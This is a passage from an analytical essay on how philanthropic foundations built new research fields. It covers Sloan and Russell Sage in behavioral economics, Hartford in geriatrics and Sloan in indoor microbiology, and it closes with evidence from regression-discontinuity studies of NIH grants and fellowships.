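Still, the first institutes probably made more difference than the recent ones. Camerer recalls that by 1998 or 2000 there were plenty of papers for a doctoral course in behavioral economics, which was much less true in 1994. Few students at the time could learn the subject at their own universities, and the institute let them meet most of the people who knew it. Students in 2026 can take courses or find supervisors at Harvard, Zurich and many other universities, so the same $200,000 adds much less to what they know, though it still introduces them to future colleagues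 and employers.

A shortage of research may have limited training in the early years. Many of the papers that Camerer had in mind came from 1997–98, when he, Loewenstein, Rabin, Thaler and Drazen Prelec spent a year or part of one together at CASBS. They met weekly to discuss drafts, and Camerer thinks the year probably tripled how fast they finished many papers. This is a participant's recollection, but it suggests that a few researchers first wrote the papers, which then gave universities something to teach.

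### A sense of mission

The field now meets most tests of independence. Economists gave it a code in their standard classification of research in 2008. The share of its articles written by American economists without European co-authors fell from about 75 percent in the 1980s to 30 percent by the end of the 2010s. The National Institutes of Health funded no projects that mentioned "nudges" (small changes in how choices are presented) before 2010, but had awarded $15 million to such projects by 2019. Kahneman won the economics Nobel in 2002 and Thaler in 2017.

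The historian Floris Heukelom argues that the foundations' money was relatively modest and that their main contribution was a "sense of mission." In his account, American foundations commonly choose a few scientists and support them until they succeed. Wanner did this with particular care and strengthened the researchers' existing wish to reform economics.

The small budget and the hostile reception in Chicago fit this account. Researchers ridiculed by senior colleagues may give up unless others are doing the same work, and the meetings regularly brought Thaler and his associates together. Behavioral Scientist's *What the Founding of Behavioral Economics Teaches Us* also emphasizes that the pioneers became close friends. But a sense of mission is hard to measure, and people who succeed tend to remember having had one. The money was also a larger commitment than it looks from outside, since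 the foundation spent nearly half of its research budget on one small group.

Other explanations do not involve the foundations. Kahneman and Tversky published their main economic paper in *Econometrica*, a leading mathematical journal, and the new group kept aiming for the top general journals, while members of the older society mostly chose specialized ones. Kahneman and Thaler never published in the *Journal of Behavioral Economics* or its 2014 successor, so their work did not look like another attempt to overthrow economics.

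Kahneman and Tversky also kept much of economists' own theory. Simon had rejected the standard account of rational choice entirely, but they accepted it as a description of how people ought to choose and offered a different formula for how people do choose. Heukelom (2012), in *Three explanations for the Kahneman-Tversky programme of the 1970s*, calls this a "friendly criticism" and adds that their experiments and vivid examples helped. Readers could try the questions on themselves and make the same mistakes. Kahneman and Tversky had all of these advantages before Sloan's first grant.

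Timing helped too. The historian Esther-Mirjam Sent has pointed out that Simon challenged economics when economists were growing more confident in its foundations. By the 1980s some of its central theories were in trouble, and economists were becoming more interested in evidence. Two Caltech economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, had already set out to discredit a finding from psychology that people's choices between gambles could contradict the prices they put on the same gambles. They listed thirteen possible reasons for it, including that the experimenters had been psychologists. They paid participants real money and took care to remove the flaws they suspected, but the contradiction remained, and they published the result in 1979.

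But timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the older society was active during the same years and had the same opportunity. The two groups differed in where they published, in their models and in the support they received, so comparing them does not show how much the foundations contributed. Judging by the dates, I think prospect theory and the 1977–78 meeting started the field, and Wanner's program probably made the group larger and more persistent. The field's name also took time to settle. *Building and Defining Behavioral Economics* (Heukelom, 2011) quotes an email in which Loewenstein remembers a meeting at CASBS where he proposed "psychological economics" and Thaler argued for "behavioral economics." Loewenstein dates the meeting to 1994, but CASBS's record of their stay suggests 1997 or 1998.

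### Did the Roundtable keep rivals out?

Svorenčík and Truc remark that the Roundtable helped a young community grow but also acted as a gatekeeper. The rules of the small-grants program, as fundsforNGOs reproduces them, give some support to the gatekeeping claim. Market experiments testing neoclassical theory, the standard account of rational buyers and sellers, were not eligible. Roundtable members could not receive the grants, but their students and collaborators could, and members could co-author the resulting papers.

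Vernon Smith, an economist then at the University of Arizona, ran the kind of market experiment that the rule excluded, in which buyers and sellers with incomplete information traded repeatedly. For goods that people buy to use, prices settled where standard theory predicted, even though no trader understood the whole market. This challenged the view that individual errors must distort markets, though his experiments with resalable assets produced bubbles and crashes. By excluding such work, the rule could have shielded the field's founders from useful evidence.

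The rule also had an ordinary purpose, since a program with $7,500 grants has to limit what it funds. It also excluded psychology experiments with no economic content. Experimental economists did belong to one of the foundation's working groups until 1988, and Wanner wrote to Smith in April 1992 for advice about the program's future. Smith shared the 2002 Nobel with Kahneman, so exclusion from the small grants evidently did not stop his work.

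Allowing members' students to compete for the grants is harder to defend. Students of the founders already had the best supervision and connections, so including them probably shifted grants toward people who would have entered the field anyway.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, argues that Kahneman, Tversky and their followers often mistake sensible judgments for errors. Most drivers, for example, say they are better than average, and researchers have taken this as evidence of overconfidence. But a few drivers have many accidents and raise the average, so about 80 percent of American drivers have fewer accidents than average. If good driving means avoiding accidents, most of those who rate themselves highly are right.

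Bhide, who largely agrees with Gigerenzer, reports that most economists do not know Gigerenzer's work. He does not blame the Roundtable for this, but says economists rarely give up an idea once they have absorbed it. Gigerenzer also rejects the standard of rationality that economists share with Kahneman and Tversky, so he would have had a hard time with or without the foundation. Simon's approach had lost its place in the program by 1985, seven years before the Roundtable existed. The foundations narrowed the field mainly when they chose whom to support at the start.

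That choice may have hurt the field. A 2022 analysis by Maier and colleagues found no evidence that nudges work once it corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. A field with more critics inside it might have discovered the problem sooner. Some criticism did come from within, though. Loewenstein, who had joined Herrnstein's working group as a young scholar, wrote in 2022 with Nick Chater that such interventions had produced disappointingly modest effects and had distracted policymakers from larger reforms.

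## Geriatrics and the Hartford Foundation

Geriatrics is the care of older people, who often have several chronic illnesses at once. The John A. Hartford Foundation spent more than thirty years trying to enlarge the field in the United States. It put most of its money into training from the beginning, whereas Sloan and Russell Sage supported a small group of behavioral economists for about ten years before running courses. Between 1982 and 2012 Hartford made 560 grants worth $451 million, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Putting Geriatric Medicine on the Map*. The scholars it supported have mostly stayed in the field and won a lot of research money. Yet the country has about a third fewer certified geriatricians than in 1996, and most of the training places for new ones go unfilled.

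### Choosing old age

Until 1979 Hartford had mainly funded biomedical research. By 1982 it was also funding work on health care costs and energy efficiency, and fellowships for young physicians who wanted research careers. John Billings, its new executive director, thought the energy proposals were getting weaker, and a RAND Corporation evaluation of the fellowships was not encouraging. In *Assessment of the Accomplishments and Impact* (2019), a review the foundation later commissioned from the consulting firm Isaacs/Jellinek, he recalls looking for an important problem that other foundations had neglected, and on which Hartford could start progress without staying involved indefinitely. He also expected aging to interest the trustees, many of whom were getting old.

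When the trustees adopted the plan in April 1983, people aged 65 and over made up 11 percent of the population and 30 percent of health care costs. In 1977 fewer than 750 American doctors had a special interest and training in caring for older people. The foundation's 1983 annual report, excerpted in the John A. Hartford Foundation's *Strategic Planning*, predicted that the number of people over 65 would rise by 40 percent by 2000 and by another 60 percent by 2025. The plan's budget for its first four years was $7 million.

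### Training the teachers

The first program paid 29 mid-career medical professors to spend a year learning geriatrics at Harvard, Johns Hopkins, Mount Sinai or the University of California, Los Angeles. Afterward, 26 of them spent significant time training others. But the foundation estimated that medical schools would need 2,000 academic geriatricians by 1990, and they had no more than 200. So in 1988 it began funding Centers of Excellence at medical schools that already had strong geriatrics programs. The centers recruited and supported fellows and junior professors, who would then teach future doctors. "We wanted to produce the trainers of the geriatricians," recalled Richard Sharpe, the program director at the time.

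In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Norman Volk, April 1, 2016* (2016), Volk, who chaired the foundation's board from 2002 to 2015, described its strategy as a "three-legged stool" of medicine, nursing and social work. Work on nursing began in earnest in 1996 with $5 million for an institute at New York University. The foundation later added nine nursing centers and awards for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Social work followed in 1998. By April 2015 the total had reached $473.7 million, which Isaacs/Jellinek divide by purpose.

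| Purpose | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Training physicians | $171.8 million | 36.3% |
| Training nurses | $87.0 million | 18.4% |
| Training social workers | $64.4 million | 13.6% |
| Training teams from several professions | $12.3 million | 2.6% |
| New models of care | $88.3 million | 18.6% |
| Policy | $23.3 million | 4.9% |
| Research and evaluation | $18.0 million | 3.8% |
| Other | $8.5 million | 1.8% |

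Hartford thus spent almost 19 times as much on training as on research and evaluation, whereas Warren Weaver's program at the Rockefeller Foundation had spent over four times as much on research as on fellowships. The actual contrast was smaller, because some of Hartford's training money paid for research. The Paul Beeson awards, for example, count as physician training, but they gave medical school faculty up to $150,000 a year for three years to do research on aging.

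### The scholars' careers

By 2015 the Centers of Excellence had supported 1,164 fellows and junior professors for $71.5 million, or about $61,000 each. Of these, 97 percent have stayed in the field. The other results come from a survey that only 29 percent of them answered. Respondents had won more than $1.1 billion in research grants, which Isaacs/Jellinek call a return of more than 15 to 1. Like Beadle's count of Nobel laureates, that ratio has no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of the centers' effect.

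Isaacs/Jellinek also estimate that the centers met roughly half the need for academic geriatricians, since 90 percent of respondents had taught in the previous year. But the foundation had projected that need for 1990, and the centers took until 2015 to meet half of it.

Two of the programs have comparison groups. In 2011 Elizabeth Bragg and colleagues compared Beeson scholars with similar researchers who held NIH career awards. The Beeson scholars were more likely to study problems typical of old age, such as falls and cognitive impairment, and more likely to stay at the institution where they had trained. The first result is unsurprising, because the program chose people who were already committed to aging research, but it does at least show that they didn't take the money and return to other subjects.

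The foundation also supported 104 doctoral students in social work. Ninety-six percent finished their dissertations, compared with 71 percent of their peers. By 2010, 47 percent had tenure-track jobs, compared with 27 percent of their peers. Part of the gap must come from choosing good students. Even if the fellowships caused all of it, 20 percentage points among 104 students would mean only about 21 additional tenure-track academics. The program cost $9.9 million, or nearly half a million dollars for each of them.

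In nursing, 280 doctoral and postdoctoral scholars had won over $200 million in grants by 2013. They had also taught 184,000 students, though this was less than 5 percent of all nursing students over the same years. At one nursing school with a Hartford center, the number of doctoral students in geriatrics rose from 2 in 2000 to 36 in 2005.

### Courses and examinations

By the early 1990s the foundation had accepted that it could not train enough specialists. "We realized there would never be enough pure-bred geriatricians," Volk told Isaacs and Jellinek. So the foundation began trying to teach some geriatrics to everyone else who treated older patients.

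Examinations were an efficient way to get doctors in other specialties to learn some geriatrics. After work Hartford supported, the American Board of Surgery added geriatrics to its certification requirements in 2000. About 1,400 general surgeons take the examination each year, so roughly 24,000 had to learn some geriatrics by 2017. Eight related specialties had followed by 2014. In nursing, the share of bachelor's programs that included geriatrics in at least one course rose from 63 percent in 1997 to 92 percent in 2003. The national association of nursing colleges later made it a required skill for every graduate. In social work, the foundation gave 67 programs $30,000 each to add material on aging, and by 2012 about 250 programs, or 40 percent of the total, had done so.

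None of this required anyone to choose geriatrics as a career, which is probably why it spread so far. It is unknown whether it improved patients' care. It seems to have lasted best where a professional body made it compulsory. In the early 2000s, Hartford gave 40 medical schools money to improve their geriatrics teaching, but medical schools do not have to teach the subject. Only one in ten now requires any clinical experience in it, down from one in four 15 years earlier, according to Seegert's *What to know about the geriatric workforce shortage*.

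### The number of geriatricians

The figures for 1977 to 1996 and for 2010 come from Isaacs/Jellinek. Those for 2000 and 2022 come from an article by the geriatrician Jerry Gurwitz, which BioEdge (2025) quotes.

| Year | Geriatricians in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 715 (survey estimate, before certification existed) |
| 1992 | 6,789 |
| 1996 | 11,184 |
| 2000 | 10,270 |
| 2010 | 8,734 |
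| 2022 | 7,413 |

The number fell again in 2026, and fewer geriatricians were newly certified than the year before, according to the *Geriatric Medicine Diplomate Report 2026* from the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies most geriatricians. The population aged 65 or older grew by 60 percent between 2000 and 2022, according to the AMA's *As population ages, need for practicing geriatricians grows more acute*. The number of certified geriatricians per older American therefore fell by about 55 percent.

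Many of the geriatricians counted in 1996 were probably already treating older patients and had only acquired a certificate. Certification began in 1988, and until 1994 doctors with substantial experience of older patients could qualify by examination alone, without a fellowship, according to Archstone Foundation's *Recommitting to Training in Geriatrics*. This is a simpler explanation for the rise before 1996 than Hartford's work, although Isaacs and Jellinek suggest that the first centers could in theory have trained enough people to add thousands of geriatricians.

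The same rule makes the later fall in certificates look worse than it was. Certificates expire after ten years, and many early holders retired or did not renew. The Archstone Foundation argues that the number of doctors doing the work has not necessarily fallen with the number of certificates. But few young doctors are replacing the early holders. The share of fellowship places filled through the national match, which pairs doctors with training programs, fell from 52 percent in 2021 to 44.2 percent in 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Geriatric residency slots go unfilled, report finds*. The University of Pittsburgh gives a lower figure, 145 of 388 places or about 37 percent, which probably refers to the next round, also held in 2025.

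Some programs may find fellows after the match. KFF Health News' *Who Will Care for Older Adults?* reports that 30 percent of fellowship places went unfilled in 2022–23, after the match had left 57 percent open.

If a geriatrician works for thirty years after training, 145 new fellows a year would eventually sustain about 4,350 geriatricians, and filling all 388 places would sustain about 11,600. The American Geriatrics Society says the country needs 20,000, which would take about 670 new fellows a year. More training places would eventually be needed, but they would make no difference until the number of applicants more than doubled.

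### Why the places stay empty

Geriatricians are among the lowest-paid medical specialists, mainly because Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, traditionally pays doctors a fee for each service, and a frail patient with five illnesses takes a long time to examine. Geriatricians also train for an extra year and often earn less than colleagues with less training. According to Isaacs/Jellinek, long hours, low prestige and student debt put people off too.

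A fellowship can make up only part of the income a doctor loses by choosing geriatrics. Suppose a general internist could earn $280,000 a year, and a geriatrics fellow earns $80,000. The training year costs the fellow $200,000 in lost income. If the fellow then earns $10,000 a year less than an internist for thirty years, the fellow loses another $300,000. A foundation could cover the lost income from the training year with a generous stipend, but making up the lower pay of 20,000 geriatricians would cost $200 million a year. Hartford's grants in aging averaged about $15 million a year.

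Employers have little reason to raise geriatricians' pay themselves. One of Hartford's grantees told Isaacs/Jellinek that geriatricians lose money for hospital systems that bill for each service, partly because they try to keep people out of the hospital. They also need a team, which the fees do not cover. Geriatric care works better in a prepaid system such as Kaiser Permanente, which saves money when its members stay well.

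Biophysics in the 1930s lacked permanent jobs for the people Weaver might have trained. Geriatrics has plenty of patients and hundreds of open training places, but the work pays too little to attract enough doctors. A foundation can easily overlook the low pay because a large need for geriatricians looks like a large demand for them.

Research careers were different because the NIH paid for them. Volk thought one of the program's biggest effects was helping researchers win government money, which kept many fellows and junior professors in the field. The National Institute on Aging, the branch of the NIH for this research, now helps pay for the Beeson awards. So academic geriatrics has another funder, while the medical specialty still depends on Medicare's fees.

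Palliative care, which relieves pain and distress in seriously ill people, grew much faster than geriatrics with far less of Hartford's money. Hartford gave $3.3 million to a center that promotes palliative care after the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation stopped funding the center. The share of hospitals with more than 50 beds that had a palliative care program rose from 24.5 percent in 2000 to 75 percent in 2015. By the time of the review, more than 7,000 doctors were certified in palliative care, about as many as in geriatrics. Hospitals had a reason to hire these doctors because palliative care saved money as well as reducing pain.

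### The change of strategy

In the foundation's 2012 annual report, its program director, Christopher Langston, wrote that "it is time to shift from our 'upstream' theory of change," meaning building up universities, to a "downstream" one, "focusing more on practice." He later told Isaacs/Jellinek, "People learned to do stuff that the real world wouldn't let them do." Another former staff member told them, "Hartford spent its money building the supply, but you need to create demand, too."

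In 2013 and 2014 the foundation made no grants to its long-standing training programs. Its largest grant of 2013, $5 million, went to a project that encouraged its 3,000 or so former scholars and grantees to change how hospitals and clinics treated older people. It now prioritizes health systems suited to older patients, support for family caregivers, and care for people who are seriously ill or dying.

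The foundation might have turned to payment sooner, but its trustees had decided long before, after fruitless meetings with senators, that they could do little about it. Some of its grantees had more success. Jürgen Unützer, a psychiatrist and former Beeson scholar, developed a way for primary care clinics to treat depressed older patients with advice from a psychiatrist. In a randomized trial it was more than twice as effective as the usual treatment, but clinics were slow to adopt it because nobody paid for the extra work. In 2016 he worked with Medicare's administrators on new billing codes, and doctors can now charge for it.

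### Would geriatrics be smaller without Hartford?

Many people in the field think American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without the John A. Hartford Foundation. Muehlhauser has little doubt of this, though he ranks the Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, as perhaps more important. A release from the foundation (2019) repeats its evaluators' conclusion that it had been instrumental in creating the field "essentially from scratch."

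Hartford did not build geriatric medicine from scratch. Geriatrics had journals, textbooks and professional societies by the early 1980s, and the Veterans Administration had encouraged geriatric programs since the 1970s, as *Geriatrics Evaluation and Management in the Veterans Administration* (Powers and Eubank, 2018) describes. "From scratch" is more plausible for nursing and social work. One person Isaacs/Jellinek interviewed remembered only five or six social work professors with training in aging when Hartford arrived.

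Much of the praise comes from people the foundation paid. Isaacs/Jellinek asked 1,731 former grantees to rate its impact on a ten-point scale, and only 163 replied, giving an average of 9.21. The evaluators also tried to find out whether older people's care had improved, but found no agreed way to measure improvement. Life expectancy at age 65 rose by 18 percent between 1980 and 2014, the same percentage as between 1950 and 1980, before Hartford took up the subject.

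Hartford's effect on the number of practicing geriatricians depends on what its teachers did. If they mainly added training places, the country would have trained almost as many geriatricians in recent years without them, because so many places are empty. If they persuaded students to enter an unpopular specialty, the country might now have well under 7,000 geriatricians without them. The only relevant figure comes from a summer research program that had trained 2,301 medical students by 2017. In 2012, 20 percent of the former participants who were practicing medicine worked in geriatrics or a related specialty, a very high share for such a small field. But the students had chosen to spend eight to twelve weeks on aging, and nobody compared them with similar students who had not.

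## Indoor microbiology and the Sloan Foundation

Indoor microbiology is the study of the bacteria, fungi and viruses in buildings, including in the air, dust and plumbing. The Sloan Foundation spent about $51 million on it between 2004 and 2019, under the name "microbiology of the built environment." Sloan mainly paid for research and spent only a few percent of the total on fellowships, whereas the Hartford Foundation had put most of its geriatrics money into training.

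### From bioterrorism to house dust

Engineers had studied dampness, mold and ventilation for decades, and they usually identified microbes by growing them in a laboratory. But over 90 percent of the microorganisms in air will not grow there, according to the Sloan Foundation's *2004 Annual Report*. Microbiologists had avoided this problem by reading DNA directly from samples of seawater, soil and the human body, but few of them had sampled buildings.

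Philanthropy New York, an association of funders, reports that some microbes in damp buildings are associated with respiratory problems, but that children exposed to certain indoor microbes early in life are less likely to develop wheezing or allergies.

Sloan became interested in indoor microbiology through its work on bioterrorism. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the foundation was studying whether air filters could protect buildings from a biological attack. It soon realized that nobody could recognize an unusual microbe in a building without knowing which ones normally live there. Paula Olsiewski, the director of Sloan's indoor microbiology program, describes this history in *Sloan Program on Microbiology of the Built Environment*, published by microBEnet, an online network for the field that Sloan paid a laboratory at the University of California, Davis, to run.

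The first grant, in 2004, was $2.5 million to a center run by Craig Venter, who had helped sequence the human genome. His team planned to sequence the DNA in air collected inside a tall building in New York City and on its roof. Sloan never made a larger grant in the program.

### What the money paid for

The total of $51 million comes from Hicks, Coil and colleagues (2019), in *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding on research community consolidation*. The average grant was $335,000, which implies about 150 grants. The median was only $125,000, so a few grants were much larger than the rest. Six universities received 55 of the grants, led by the University of Colorado, Boulder, with 15.

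Sloan does not publish a breakdown of the grants by type, but microBEnet kept a list of about 115 of them, from 2004 to mid-2016. The titles on that list give a rough breakdown.

| Type of grant | Number |
|---|---|
| Research projects, including new laboratory methods | about 60 |
| Meetings, workshops and short courses | about 25 |
| Postdoctoral fellowships | 11 |
| Databases, software and sensors | 10 |
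| A research center at the University of Oregon | 3 |
| The microBEnet network | 3 |
| Studies by the National Academy of Sciences | 2 |

Research probably received a much larger share of the money than of the grants. According to the Sloan Foundation's *MoBE Postdoctoral Fellows*, each fellow received $120,000 over two years, so the 11 fellowships cost $1.3 million, or 2.6 percent of the total. Sloan invited further applications in 2016, but twice as many fellows would still have cost only about 5 percent. Sloan paid $128,115 for a workshop in 2006, and at that price all 25 meetings would have cost about $3.2 million, or 6 percent.

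Some of the research money also paid for training. According to the Sloan Foundation's *Grants Database*, a two-year grant of $586,500 to the University of Ottawa in 2014, for work on fungi in house dust, was to train at least two postdoctoral fellows, a graduate student and four undergraduates. That one project may have trained more people than a year of fellowships, which supported three or four fellows.

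Most of Sloan's early grants went to scientists who were cataloguing microbes or inventing ways to detect, grow or photograph them. The Oregon center, the microBEnet network and a research consortium at the University of California, Berkeley, all began in 2010. The fellowships followed in 2013. In behavioral economics, too, researchers had received support for about ten years before any training program began.

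### How Olsiewski put the teams together

Olsiewski often gave a single grant to people from both sides. The Oregon center, which Sloan founded with $1.8 million, paired the ecologist Jessica Green with the architect G.Z. Brown. The Berkeley consortium had seven senior researchers, including specialists in fungi, atmospheric chemistry and indoor air.

By 2012 Olsiewski thought there had been enough surveys of which microbes live where. In a letter that year, she invited proposals for up to four studies and ruled out more surveys (Olsiewski, 2012). Three grants on microBEnet's list began on the date given in the letter, and all three were about materials. One team studied how pipes affect the microbes in a building's plumbing, another how microbes settle on different office surfaces, and the third how to test building materials.

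Microbiologists and building scientists still did not contribute equally. In 2014, when Sloan had spent about $35 million, it paid for a workshop on the problem. According to the workshop's report, *Building science to advance research in the microbiology of the built environment*, microbiologists had led most of the work and building scientists had played a supporting role. Sloan's next grants suggest it took this seriously. In 2012 the microbiologist Greg Caporaso had led the study of office surfaces, with the engineer Jeffrey Siegel as one of his partners. In November 2014 Siegel received a grant to study how moisture affects fungi on indoor surfaces, with Caporaso as his partner.

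Olsiewski also brought microbiology to the engineers' conferences. Sloan paid $63,778 for a symposium on microbes at Indoor Air 2011 in Austin and for similar sessions in Hong Kong and elsewhere. In 2014 it paid researchers to add building measurements to a federally funded study of insects and microbes in homes, which was probably much cheaper than starting a new study.

### Measuring a field by who publishes together

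Daniel Hicks and colleagues tried to test whether the program had created a research community. They built a network of researchers, linking any two who had published a paper together. If a field is forming, separate groups should become connected and the number of links should grow.

They first had to decide who belonged to Sloan's community. They identified 327 papers that the program had funded by the end of 2017, and kept the 307 with a standard identifier. Anyone who had written at least two of these papers counted as a funded researcher, as did anyone who had written one and published often in the same journals. This gave just over 400 people.

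For comparison, they took the journals in which the funded papers appeared and dropped *PLOS One* and 14 others that publish on almost everything. In the remaining 97 journals, they found the authors who had published most often without Sloan's money. After cleaning the data, they had 698 authors. They then collected up to 200 papers by each person in both groups, going back to 1999, 85,306 in total.

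They calculated eight statistics for each year, and two of them matter most. Density is the share of all possible pairs who have published together. In a network of N researchers with L linked pairs,

density = L / (N(N − 1)/2).

Transitivity is the probability that two people who have each published with the same colleague have also published with each other.

Both groups became more connected over time, but the funded group connected faster. Its density reached about 10 percent around 2012 and stayed near there, while the comparison group's never rose above about 2.5 percent. Transitivity was above 60 percent in both groups in 2008 and 2009. It then rose to nearly 90 percent in the funded group and fell to around 50 percent in the comparison group. The results barely changed when Hicks and colleagues rewired 5 percent of the links at random or left out researchers with fewer than 50 papers.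 They concluded that the program had increased collaboration.

A density of 10 percent among 400 people means that each has published with about 40 of the others on average, while 2.5 percent in the larger comparison group means about 17 coauthors each. Density tends to fall as a group grows, because people can work with only so many others, although Hicks and colleagues regard it as unaffected by size. If 400 people each had 17 coauthors in the group, its density would be 4.3 percent, so size explains part of the gap, but less than half.

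The choice of the two groups is a more serious problem. Most funded researchers qualified because they had coauthored Sloan-funded papers, so their network was bound to become denser once those papers began to appear in 2008. The comparison authors only had to publish often in the same journals. Some did not study related subjects, and Hicks and colleagues found neuroscientists and news writers among them. A fairer comparison would use rejected applicants to the program, or people who published papers funded by another grant program.

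Long author lists could also account for much of the result. A paper with 100 authors links 4,950 pairs of people, and a network of 400 people with 10 percent density has only about 8,000 linked pairs. Such a paper also raises transitivity, because everyone on it becomes a coauthor of everyone else. At 10 percent density, the average researcher had published with only a tenth of the group, which doesn't fit Hicks and colleagues' interpretation of the 2012 peak as a sign that almost everyone in the collaboration was working directly with almost everyone else.

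The timing is also odd. Papers appear two or three years after the research, so Hicks and colleagues date the formation of the community to between 2008 and 2010. But only 22 of the about 115 grants on microBEnet's list began before July 2010, and the Oregon center, the network and the Berkeley consortium had not yet started. Either a few early grants did most to form the community, or Sloan was funding people who would have worked together anyway, as some had before 2004.

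The study also could not measure whether the program achieved its main aim of getting microbiologists and building scientists to work together. Hicks and colleagues emailed 80 funded researchers to ask how much of their work fell into each area, and 30 replied. They then looked for a way to classify everyone else from their publications but found none. David Coil, a co-author, writes in microBEnet's *Network analysis of the Sloan-funded MoBE program publications* (2019) that the team saw many more collaborations between the two disciplines but could not put this in the paper.

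Sloan funded the work of two of the four authors, Coil and Jonathan Eisen, and Eisen ran microBEnet. The paper states that funders had no role in the study, and its data and code are public. Still, Coil called the result "Not really a surprise."

Even a perfect study of this kind would measure only part of what makes a field. As Hicks and colleagues acknowledge, a network of coauthors does not show whether people share standards for good research, and it has no information about jobs or students. A high density may also mean that a field is small and still depends on one funder. In a field of 10,000 people, a density of 10 percent would require each person to have about 1,000 coauthors on average.

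### After Sloan

Sloan prepared for its departure well in advance. One of the program's stated strategies was to attract money from federal agencies, and the foundation's *2006 Annual Report* already lists introducing government funders to the subject as a purpose of that year's workshop. In 2014 the American Association for the Advancement of Science organized a symposium and a Capitol Hill briefing in Washington with the program's support (AAAS 2014). The Environmental Protection Agency and NASA later helped pay for a National Academies study, *Microbiomes of the Built Environment* (2017), which set out a research agenda.

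The last renewals came in 2017. The Oregon center received a final $1 million, partly to develop a way to fund itself through work with industry. In November 2019 Sloan paid for a meeting of 27 people at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, partly to discuss the field's long-term momentum. Two of the 11 postdoctoral fellows attended, including Fangqiong Ling, who had moved from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Washington University in St. Louis.

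A few months later the COVID-19 pandemic made indoor air a public concern. Journalists asked whether testing for the virus would help buildings reopen. Olsiewski moved to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where she has worked on a model law for inspecting indoor air and on far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that may kill airborne germs safely.

The pandemic may have helped the study of indoor air more than it helped indoor microbiology. Sloan's researchers had mostly asked which microbes live together in a building and why. In 2020 people wanted to know how to stop one virus, and engineers could often answer with ventilation and filters, which they had studied long before the program. We also can't know how the field would have done without the pandemic, because it began so soon after the grants ended.

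The field did get research money from another funder. In 2022 the National Science Foundation gave $26 million over five years to a new center for designing buildings that discourage harmful microbes and encourage useful ones (Work in Mind, *US researchers to investigate built environment microbial communities to support healthier buildings*, 2022). The grant averages $5.2 million a year, compared with about $3.4 million for Sloan, and can be renewed for another five years. Publication figures are less helpful. The number of Sloan-funded papers peaked in 2016, two years after the number of active grants, but it would have fallen after the money ended even if the field was thriving.

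Indoor microbiology has therefore continued without its first funder, but as a shared subject within older fields. Its researchers mostly work in departments of engineering, microbiology and architecture, much as cognitive neuroscientists work in psychology and biology. The Oregon center is now part of an Institute for Health in the Built Environment, along with an older laboratory for energy-efficient buildings, and microbes are one of the institute's several topics. Federal, local and industry money funds the center, according to the BioBE Center's *About BioBE*.

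Project grants could achieve this much partly because others had already paid to train the scientists. Like Warren Weaver in the 1930s, Olsiewski could recruit established scientists, and their universities kept employing them after her grants ended.

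## Studies that measure what fellowships and grants produce

The histories of Sloan's and Hartford's programs can't show how those fields would have developed without the money. Economists have better evidence on large government programs because they can compare the later careers of funded applicants with those of the thousands who were rejected. Most of this evidence comes from American biomedical research, which was already a large field. The studies measure how much more a scientist publishes with a grant, or how much more often a trainee stays in research. All of them concern established fields, and none measures whether money creates a new one.

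### Regression discontinuity

Scientists who win grants publish more than those who don't, partly because reviewers choose better scientists. Regression discontinuity reduces this selection bias by comparing only applicants close to the funding cutoff. Suppose reviewers rank 1,000 applications and the agency funds 200. The 200th and 201st applications are probably about equally good, but only one gets the money. If applicants just above the cutoff later publish more than those just below it, the money is the most likely reason.

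Agencies do not follow the ranking exactly. Officials sometimes fund an application from below the line, and a rejected applicant can try again and win. Economists therefore divide the jump in later publications at the line by the jump in the share of applicants who get a grant:

effect of a grant = (jump in papers) / (jump in the probability of funding).

Suppose 70 percent of applicants just above the funding line eventually get a grant, compared with 20 percent of those just below it. If the first group publishes 14.5 papers each over five years and the second publishes 14.0, the effect of a grant is the difference in papers (0.5) divided by the difference in the share funded (0.5), or one paper.

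The result applies only to applicants near the funding cutoff. This is useful to a funder deciding how to spend its next dollar, because a slightly larger budget would go to these applicants. It provides little evidence about what the money did for the strongest applicants.

### One extra paper

In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011), the economists Jacob and Lefgren examined every application from 1980 to 2000 for an R01, the NIH's standard research grant. A grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, a 7 percent increase on the roughly 14 papers these scientists would have published without it. Jacob and Lefgren attribute the small effect to competition among funders, which means that a scientist who just misses an NIH grant usually finds money elsewhere and continues the work.

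Their companion study from the same year, *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, covered applications over the same period for NIH fellowships that support postdocs, who hold temporary research posts after a doctorate. A fellowship also led to about one more paper in five years, but that was an increase of about 20 percent, because these postdocs would otherwise have published only about five.

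The fellowship, which pays a salary for up to three years, costs far less. In 2008 the NIH program that includes these fellowships spent about $751 million on 16,370 people, 1,487 of them postdoctoral fellows, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research digest (NBER, 2018). That is about $46,000 per person per year, so two or three years cost $92,000 to $138,000, though postdocs probably cost somewhat more than the graduate students in the program. By this rough estimate, an extra paper from a research grant costs 12 to 18 times as much as one from a fellowship.

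Both papers actually cost less, because rejected applicants can find other money. If a rejected grant applicant raises $1.2 million of the $1.7 million elsewhere, the NIH's decision changed the scientist's budget by only $500,000. A rejected postdoc can often draw a salary from a supervisor's grant, and if that salary would have covered $80,000 of a $120,000 fellowship, the fellowship added only $40,000. Fellowships remain much cheaper per paper unless other funders replace a far larger share of the lost research grants.

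This doesn't mean the NIH should move its budget from grants to fellowships. A fellowship pays the postdoc, while equipment, supplies and supervision usually come from someone else's research grant. If the NIH stopped awarding R01s, many fellows would have nowhere to work. Counting only the applicant's own papers also misses much of what a grant buys, since grants employ students, postdocs and technicians. The largest effects of research funding are on papers without the lead scientist's name.

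A fellowship is also meant to start a career, and five years of publications are a poor measure of that. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) estimated that an NIH postdoctoral fellowship raised the chance of later winning an R01 by 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points, or 46 to 61 additional R01 winners per 1,000 fellows. At $92,000 to $138,000 per fellow, each additional winner cost between $1.5 million and $3 million. By comparison, Hartford paid at least about half a million dollars for each additional social work academic.

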